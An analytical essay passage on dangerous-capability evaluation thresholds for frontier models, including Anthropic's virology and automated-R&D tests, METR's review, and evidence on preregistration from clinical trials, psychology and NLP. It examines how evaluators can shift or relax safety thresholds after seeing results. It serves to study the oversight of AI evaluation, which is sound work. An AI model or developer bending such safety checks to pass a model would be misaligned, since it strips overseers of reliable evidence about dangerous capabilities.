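In May 2025, Anthropic published both kinds of threshold for two tests in which a model works through the steps of acquiring a dangerous virus. It also ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without Claude's help. The trial measured "uplift", the average score with Claude divided by the average score without it. Anthropic wanted to know whether its models could significantly help people with basic technical training, in which case the models would need protections it calls ASL-3.

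| Test | Low concern | High concern | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | below 50% | above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | below 50% | above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Planning trial (uplift) | at most 2.8 times | at least 5 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |

Three of the four virology scores fall between the thresholds, where Anthropic's rule was to evaluate further. Sonnet 4 was in this range on both tasks, but Anthropic released it without ASL-3 protections, partly because its uplift was low and outside experts found little added risk. Opus 4's uplift was also below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that figure to rule the capability out and added the protections as a precaution.

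That caution seems right. The people without Claude scored 25% on average, give or take 13 points. If they had averaged 22%, Opus 4's uplift would have been about 2.9.

### What companies should disclose

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, nonprofits and AI companies. Their standard has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, and a company can meet each one partly or fully.

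For partial credit on thresholds, a company must say whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, it must also say which scores would be such evidence, briefly justify them, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test. If the test mattered little to the safety assessment, it only has to say so.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds before the run because it makes evaluators more impartial. Another of their criteria is that companies report what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion, and whether they registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. The aim is to prevent companies from changing their standards after seeing the results. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as one example of what can go wrong when companies supply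 the evidence for their own safety claims.

But a company can get full credit on both criteria while admitting that it chose every threshold after testing, because the standard covers only the quality of reporting.

Government guidance is less demanding. In 2026, the AAIMES Network, an international network of AI safety institutes, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* on the Canadian government's website. The network asks evaluators to disclose a test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. It doesn't ask them to fix thresholds in advance or say when they chose them.

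Their advice on uncertainty still matters for thresholds. In their example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. An evaluator with a threshold of 80% couldn't be confident that the model's true accuracy was above it.

The network also advises evaluators to withhold details that could help an attacker. Anthropic keeps some thresholds for weapons tests secret for this reason, but shares its full assessment with outside testing partners. A company can therefore commit to a secret threshold by giving it to a third party before testing.

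### How many companies publish thresholds?

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used the STREAM criteria to assess the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the companies said concretely what results would have changed its conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results into a verdict. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" in advance and used them internally.

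All three reviewers helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, though they invited the companies to object. They also chose companies that already disclosed more than most, so the rest of the industry probably does worse.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, analysed more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. The survey didn't count thresholds, and it leaves commitments made before a run to preregistration systems. Nobody seems to have counted how many model reports use thresholds fixed in advance.

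Even a threshold fixed in advance may not have had outside review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 25% on third-party validation of its risk models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI bases its capability thresholds on these models, and its own Safety Advisory Group approves them.

### A threshold announced in advance

Anthropic's 50% and 80% thresholds were already public when it used them again in February 2026 to test a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored 79% on the first virology task and 90% on the second. Anthropic described the 79% as at the threshold, although it could have said the model fell short.

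But the result mattered little, because Anthropic was already applying ASL-3 protections to Opus 4.6 and ran these tests mostly to compare it with earlier models. The open question was whether the model needed ASL-4, the next level, which is for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program.

In one trial, PhD-level experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had registered that an average below 4.5 failures in the group using the model would be an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, which it believes better reflects the obstacles people face when carrying out such instructions in the physical world.

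The experts who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so changing the threshold made no difference this time. But if a later model's users averaged three failures, the old threshold would trigger a warning and the new one wouldn't. Readers can see this because Anthropic disclosed both thresholds.

The conditions also changed between trials. Experts using the previous model, Opus 4.5, averaged only 5.6 failures, but they had four days instead of three. A fixed threshold is harder to interpret if the test's difficulty changes.

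### A survey in place of a test

Opus 4.6 passed other thresholds so easily that Anthropic stopped relying on them. Anthropic was testing whether the model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In one task, the model had to make a piece of code run at least 100 times faster. Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup at best with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. It also passed the thresholds on most of the other tasks.

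Anthropic concluded that these tests could no longer rule the capability out, and said it would discontinue them. It based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, and set no rule-out threshold in advance. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

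Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found problems with this evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The least worrying answer on the form was a chance below 50%, so even 16 such answers would not have ruled out a substantial risk. METR also warned that the follow-up could bias the results. Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, so their number could fall but not rise. However, METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

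METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any risky field of science. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it released the model.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement?

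The survey shows why a fixed threshold would help. If Anthropic had decided beforehand that three worrying first answers would keep it from ruling the capability out, the result would have been clear, because five people gave such answers. Instead, Anthropic said only that it would expect "many" such answers about a model with the capability, and readers can't tell whether five out of 16 is many.

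The main argument for using judgement instead of fixed pass marks is that tests become outdated quickly. Human experts averaged 22.1% on a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio, and Anthropic used this score as its threshold. By May 2025, Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning scores were too high to be informative, because even an older Claude model had beaten the experts. SecureBio later found that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. A company that treated 22.1% as proof of danger would have had to restrict its models based on one test alone.

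Replacing an old test also means choosing a new threshold. R&D World reported in 2026 that one configuration of OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra succeeded about 39% of the time on that test. Evaluators could not use a threshold chosen for ExploitBench to judge whether 39% on the new test is worrying.

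As with ordinary benchmarks, the result can also depend on how the test is configured, so a model may fall short of a threshold for the wrong reason. OpenAI gave o3 an easier version of the virology test, with one correct option per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. Reed and colleagues point out that on SecureBio's recommended version, which requires selecting every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A rule based on improvement over the previous model would have missed this difference on OpenAI's version.

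These are good reasons not to let a single score decide a release, but weaker reasons to leave thresholds open. A company can fix a rule-out threshold and retire the test once models pass it. But if it treats low scores as reassuring, it should accept that a high score removes some of that reassurance. To its credit, Anthropic accepted this for Opus 4.6. It called its case for ruling the capability out weaker than for any previous model, and promised an additional report on sabotage risk.

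Anthropic has since come to rely even more on judgement. According to *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's testing of a later model, the company's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones.

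### Who may change a threshold?

Companies can combine fixed thresholds with judgement by announcing in advance who may change a threshold and on what evidence. Reed and colleagues suggest that a company publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk. The company could revise this set as it learns more. McCaslin and colleagues also accept later changes if the company discloses them.

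At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has a dangerous capability, after considering all the evidence. They know the model well, but the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue. The process would be stronger if the company needed an outsider's agreement to relax a threshold or disregard one that a model had crossed. To get it, the company would have to show, for example, that some test questions were faulty, preferably before anyone saw the new model's score.

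The company should still be free to add protections on its own judgement, as Anthropic did for Opus 4. Adding protections should be easier than relaxing them because commercial pressure mostly pushes towards release. This would cause some unnecessary delays, especially when an old test produces a false alarm.

Companies can also decide before testing how they will use expert judgement. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company tells the British and American safety institutes before testing that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that more than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger protections. Anthropic could likewise have decided in advance how many worrying survey answers would matter, and followed up with all 16 people.

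Outside reviewers also need to be free to publish what they find. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review. It didn't use the veto or remove anything, but METR wants future agreements to let companies redact only sensitive information.

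## Does committing in advance make findings more reliable?

Committing to criteria in advance should make findings more reliable, but it takes extra work and sometimes leaves researchers with a worse analysis than they would have chosen later. Researchers in medicine and psychology have preregistered studies for long enough to provide some evidence on reliability, but almost all of it compares researchers who chose to register their plans with researchers who didn't.

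### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. The investigators registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

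Registration requires investigators to name their main outcome in advance, so they can't pick the most successful one afterwards. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, much like the earlier ones.

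But other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running its trials. Tougher comparisons don't explain the drop, because the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop.

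The share of trials finding a benefit fell just as steeply among those that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, from 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards. These trials are worth comparing separately because 16 of the 30 earlier trials used an intermediate outcome, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A treatment can improve such outcomes without preventing any deaths.

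The timing of registration is a bigger problem. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, and two of those 18 were published in 2000. The public registry therefore can't have committed their investigators to a main outcome at the start, though they may have fixed one in a private protocol years before registering.

Comparing trials of the same treatment avoids some of these problems. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* found that trials of exercise after knee replacement showed smaller effects if the investigators had registered them in advance. The registered trials also had a lower risk of bias in other ways and more often reported dropouts and harms. Careful investigators may be more likely to register their trials and less likely to exaggerate a treatment's effect.

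### Late registration

Medical journal editors made advance registration a condition of publication in 2005. Many investigators still registered late or not at all, according to *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016). *Registration of published randomized trials* reports that the share of published trials with any registration rose from 25% to 52% between 2005 and 2015.

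*Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials published in journals of digestive and liver medicine from 2017 to 2021. Investigators registered 312 of them, 63 only retrospectively. Nearly a third of the trials (113) thus had no advance registration, more than a decade after the editors' rule. Readers can't tell from a late registry entry whether the investigators kept to a plan.

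### Registered Reports and ordinary preregistration

Most psychologists who commit in advance post a plan and later submit the finished paper to a journal. Others submit a Registered Report, for which the journal reviews the plan and, before anyone knows the results, agrees to publish the study.

Registered Reports contain far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Scheel and colleagues in which the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of Registered Reports and 96% of ordinary papers. Some of this gap must come from the journals, which publish Registered Reports whatever the outcome and may reject ordinary papers with null results. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports when they doubt a hypothesis, for example to check a famous finding.

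Van den Akker and colleagues left out Registered Reports to study preregistration on its own. They took 193 studies that had earned a prize or badge for preregistration and matched each with an unregistered paper from the same year that cited many of the same sources.

| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect (as a correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
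| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |
| Calculated the sample size needed | 55% | 23% |

The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they reported positive results just as often. Chance could explain the difference in average effect (p = 0.175). Vaccaro cites this study among her evidence that preregistration leads to smaller effects and more null results, but it doesn't support that claim.

The comparison by van den Akker and colleagues isn't strong evidence against preregistration either. In the preregistered studies, they counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis. In the others, they couldn't tell which results the researchers had meant as tests, so they counted almost everything in the results section. They believe that including minor results lowered the share of positive ones in those studies, which could have hidden a real difference between the two groups.

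They had preregistered their own study but departed from the plan in one analysis. They realized that their method for unregistered papers assumed every hypothesis predicted an effect, so they dropped the preregistered hypotheses that predicted none. They reported the result both ways, and it hardly changed (p = 0.96 and p = 0.98).

### More null results don't prove more reliability

Suppose two groups of psychologists each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The first group has a false-positive rate of 5%, and 30% of its hypotheses are true. It will get positive results 27.5% of the time:

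0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275

The second group gets positive results 65% of the time. If 30% of its hypotheses are true, as in the first group, its false-positive rate must be about 59%, close to what Simmons and colleagues produced by combining four freedoms. But if 80% of its hypotheses are true, its false-positive rate could be 5%, the same as the first group's. So we can't tell from the share of positive results whether the second group has bad practices or better hypotheses.

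Parapsychology comes closer to a fair test, because most scientists think that psychic powers don't exist and that any positive result is therefore false. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared registered and unregistered papers from 17 years of a parapsychology journal that began reviewing study plans in advance in the mid-1970s. They found what they call circumstantial evidence that advance review reduced questionable practices, but their comparison was also observational.

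None of these comparisons randomly assigned research teams to preregister or not, and none had other teams repeat the experiments with new data. A study that did both would provide stronger evidence.

### Two templates for AI research

Vaccaro argues for preregistering AI experiments using evidence from psychology and from her anchoring simulation, which showed how much results vary with the configuration. She doesn't compare preregistered AI studies with unregistered ones. AI researchers could do so fairly easily by rerunning both kinds of study on fresh items and comparing how much the scores fall.

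*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a preregistration template for researchers who train models to predict outcomes from data. One of its examples is predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first as a success and never mention the second.

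The template has two parts. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data they will set aside for testing, the measure of success and the methods they will compare against. After choosing a model but before testing it, they record its settings, any changes to the first part and whether they have already looked at the test data. The split lets them experiment with models during training without changing the question to suit the results.

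Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the preregistration template to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. Several needed reminders to commit to specific choices. One decided during training that there was a better way to fill in missing answers, but kept to the registered method. The students had just heard an explanation of why preregistration matters, yet when asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three described adjusting the model and using the test data again, which would make the new score too high on average. There was no comparison group, so the exercise shows how people use the template but not whether it improves their results. Co-author Jessica Hullman warns in the blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that preregistration is still an honor system and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee of valid estimates.

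Vaccaro's template is for experiments that use AI models as subjects. Researchers record the exact model version, its settings, the limits on tokens and retries, and the full text of every prompt. For a model they reach through a company's servers, they also record the date, because the company may change the model without changing its name. They name the main outcome, the rule for interpreting it, and how they will handle refusals and unreadable replies. If another model will grade the answers, they record its version and prompt too.

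They must also disclose their pilots, including how many prompts and models they tried, and attest that data collection hasn't begun.

The template allows plans with several stages if the rules for moving between them are fixed in advance. In Vaccaro's example, researchers register that they will lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy falls below 20% and switch to harder questions if it exceeds 90%. She wants conferences and journals to ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why.

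### If a rerun costs a dollar, why register?

Horton and colleagues, three economists whom Vaccaro quotes, argue that preregistration makes sense when experiments are expensive. When one costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try configurations until one works. She draws a comparison with meta-analysis, where combining published studies costs almost nothing, yet registering the plan is now widely endorsed.

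Horton and colleagues are partly right, because experiments that take little time or money to run are also easy for readers to check. But a useful check needs new items, and preferably other configurations, and someone has to do it before people act on the result. Few readers have the time or money to repeat tests that need expert judges or days of work by an agent.

Vaccaro disputes a common view among machine-learning researchers that open code is a better safeguard than committing in advance. She argues that published code lets others reproduce one set of choices but doesn't show which others the researchers tried and dropped. She also expects reviewers working to deadlines to rarely test the alternatives themselves.

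Sharing code still lets others find errors that a registered plan can't reveal. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, cite research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing. They ask for both open code and a registered plan in trials that randomly give some people access to AI. At the stricter levels of their guidelines, an outside party checks that the code produces the reported results and that the plan predates the data.

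### Does a plan prevent discovery?

Some researchers worry that following a plan will make them miss surprises. Vaccaro replies, much as Simmons and colleagues did, that they can still explore if they label the results exploratory, and can then register a follow-up.

Ratings of published papers partly support her view. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigor and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. But they could rate only completed studies, so the ratings wouldn't show whether the need for a plan had put researchers off more adventurous projects.

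Some projects don't suit a plan made in advance. A student in Hofman and colleagues' exercise realized that his earlier work, which identified unexpected behaviors in language models, would have been hard to preregister. Requiring plans for that kind of work would probably produce vague ones.

### When a departure improves the test

The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends preregistration using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. A test with a 5% false-positive rate can therefore have a severity of at least 95%. Changing the analysis to suit the data raises the false-positive rate and makes the test less severe. Lakens argues that a registered plan lets readers see whether this happened.

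Supporters of preregistration allow researchers to depart from a plan for good reasons, such as discovering that the data violate an assumption. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, argues that this undermines Lakens's defense of preregistration. If researchers may change the analysis whenever the sample seems to justify it, they would have made other changes with other samples. Nobody knows how many, so the true false-positive rate is unknown. In his view, a plan that allows such changes doesn't help readers judge severity any better than having no plan.

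This is Gelman and Loken's forking-paths argument applied to changes researchers make to improve a study. The argument seems right about the revised analysis, but researchers can also report the planned one, whose false-positive rate is known if its assumptions hold.

If a plan's assumptions are false, departing from it can make the test more severe. In one simulation in *Before the Choice*, the original rule let a useless probe pass every time. The researcher replaced the rule before collecting the new data and used simulations to measure the new rule's false-positive rate, so Rubin's objection doesn't apply to that change.

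Rubin also argues that preregistration doesn't help readers judge severity as the philosopher Karl Popper defined it. Popper compared how probable the evidence is with and without the hypothesis:

severity = p(evidence, given the hypothesis and background knowledge) / p(evidence, given background knowledge alone)

This ratio has no term for how or when the researcher chose the hypothesis or the evidence. Popper trusted other scientists to correct for one researcher's bias by criticizing and retesting the claim.

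However, the ratio depends on how fully the researcher describes the evidence. Suppose background knowledge implies that a model's true score is 70%, and a new hypothesis implies that it is 76%. On 300 items, the chance of reaching 73% in one run is about 89% under the hypothesis and 13% without it, so the severity is about 7. If the evidence is that the best of ten independent runs reached 73%, the chances are nearly 100% under the hypothesis and about 75% without it, so the severity is about 1.3. Readers need to know about the other nine runs to choose the right calculation, and they are more likely to know if the researcher had to register a plan and disclose pilots.

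### The debate in language processing

Researchers in natural language processing have argued about preregistration since van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed it for the field in 2021. Under the proposal, journals or conferences would review study plans before the experiments were run. Supporters hoped this would separate tests from exploration, discourage researchers from searching for a favorable dataset, get more negative results published, and reduce the rush to publish first.

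*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments for and against preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic points out that most NLP papers reuse public datasets, so researchers may already know the data well when they register a study, whereas a doctor can register a trial before treating the first patient. The supporter answers that preregistration would encourage people to build new test sets, which the field needs anyway.

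The sceptic also doubts that registration would produce many useful negative results. A researcher can show that a technique sometimes helps by finding one setting where it does, but would have to try every setting to show that it never helps. This difference matters less for evaluations of a particular model on a particular test, where a failure can be as informative as a pass.

Public plans could also worsen the race to be first. A team could claim an idea by registering it, which takes much less work than running the experiment, and so discourage others from testing it. A team that has publicly predicted a result may be more reluctant to admit that the prediction failed.

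Søgaard and colleagues recommend requiring preregistration only for confirmatory research where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as work on medical or legal systems. They argue that stricter rules prevent some true findings as well as false ones, and that in most NLP research others can correct mistakes quickly.

By that standard, dangerous-capability tests are strong candidates for preregistration. But Søgaard and colleagues mainly worry about false positives, while the most serious mistake in a safety test is usually missing a capability the model has. A plan for such a test should therefore also commit the evaluators to a minimum effort to elicit the capability.

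### How to register a multiverse

Any single configuration is somewhat arbitrary, even if researchers register it. Vaccaro suggests that they register a multiverse instead, by listing every model, prompt and setting they will try and promising to report all the results. They also need to register a rule for combining those results into a conclusion.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether Model A is better than Model B. She registers four prompt templates, three decoding settings and two scoring methods, or 24 configurations in total. Model A leads by 4 points in 18 of them and trails by 3 points in the other 6.

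| Possible rule for "Model A is better" | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Its average lead is at least 2 points | 2.25 points | yes |
| It leads in at least 80% of configurations | 75% | no |
| It leads even in its worst configuration | trails by 3 points | no |

A researcher who registered only the list could still choose the verdict afterwards by choosing the rule for summarizing the results. The right rule depends on the claim. An average suits someone who will use the models in many different ways, and the worst case suits someone who needs a model to be dependable however people use it. Vaccaro also suggests partial pooling, or a specification curve, which shows all the results from lowest to highest.

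The list of configurations can also favor a conclusion. If the evaluator had added six near-copies of configurations where Model A leads, for example with slightly different punctuation, Model A would lead in 24 of 30 and pass the 80% rule. She could guard against this by including only settings that other researchers already use, as Li and colleagues did in *SafetyRepro*.

The configurations in a multiverse analysis aren't all independent tests, even when there are many of them. If all 24 configurations use the same 300 items, an unusual set of items could favor Model A in most of the configurations. The evaluator needs either a measure of uncertainty that accounts for the shared items or a second set of items.

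### Comparing the alternatives

Each safeguard deals with a different source of error, so researchers often need more than one.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One registered plan | Changing the outcome, exclusions or threshold to suit the results | The configuration may be unusual, or the winner of an undisclosed search |
| Multiverse analysis | A conclusion that depends on one configuration | The researchers may choose the list or the aggregation rule to suit the claim |
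| Hidden test set | Tuning a model to the test answers | Developers may submit many versions and publish the best |
| Independent replication | Luck, and mistakes by the original team | Both teams may use the same faulty test |
| Full table of cells | Leaving out bad results, or hiding them in an average | The table may omit whole models or runs |

With a hidden test set, an organizer keeps the correct answers secret and scores each team's predictions. Hofman and colleagues describe this as an improvement on letting researchers set aside their own test data. It also doesn't rely on researchers' honesty the way a private plan does. But it works only if the field already agrees on the task and the measure of success, and organizers need to limit submissions or report how many each team made.

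Replication is the most direct check on a finding's reliability because it tests the claim again with new data. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioral sciences show the same pattern when replicated. They also note that getting the same numbers from the original data and code is weak evidence that a finding will hold up in new data.

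When a test is cheap and the model is public, readers may learn more from a table of cells and a replication on fresh items than from a registered plan. A company deciding whether to release a new model can't wait for outsiders to replicate its tests, and it may have to keep some of the results secret. Registering the plan with a third party is much more valuable in that case, because outsiders may be unable to check the result before the company acts on it.
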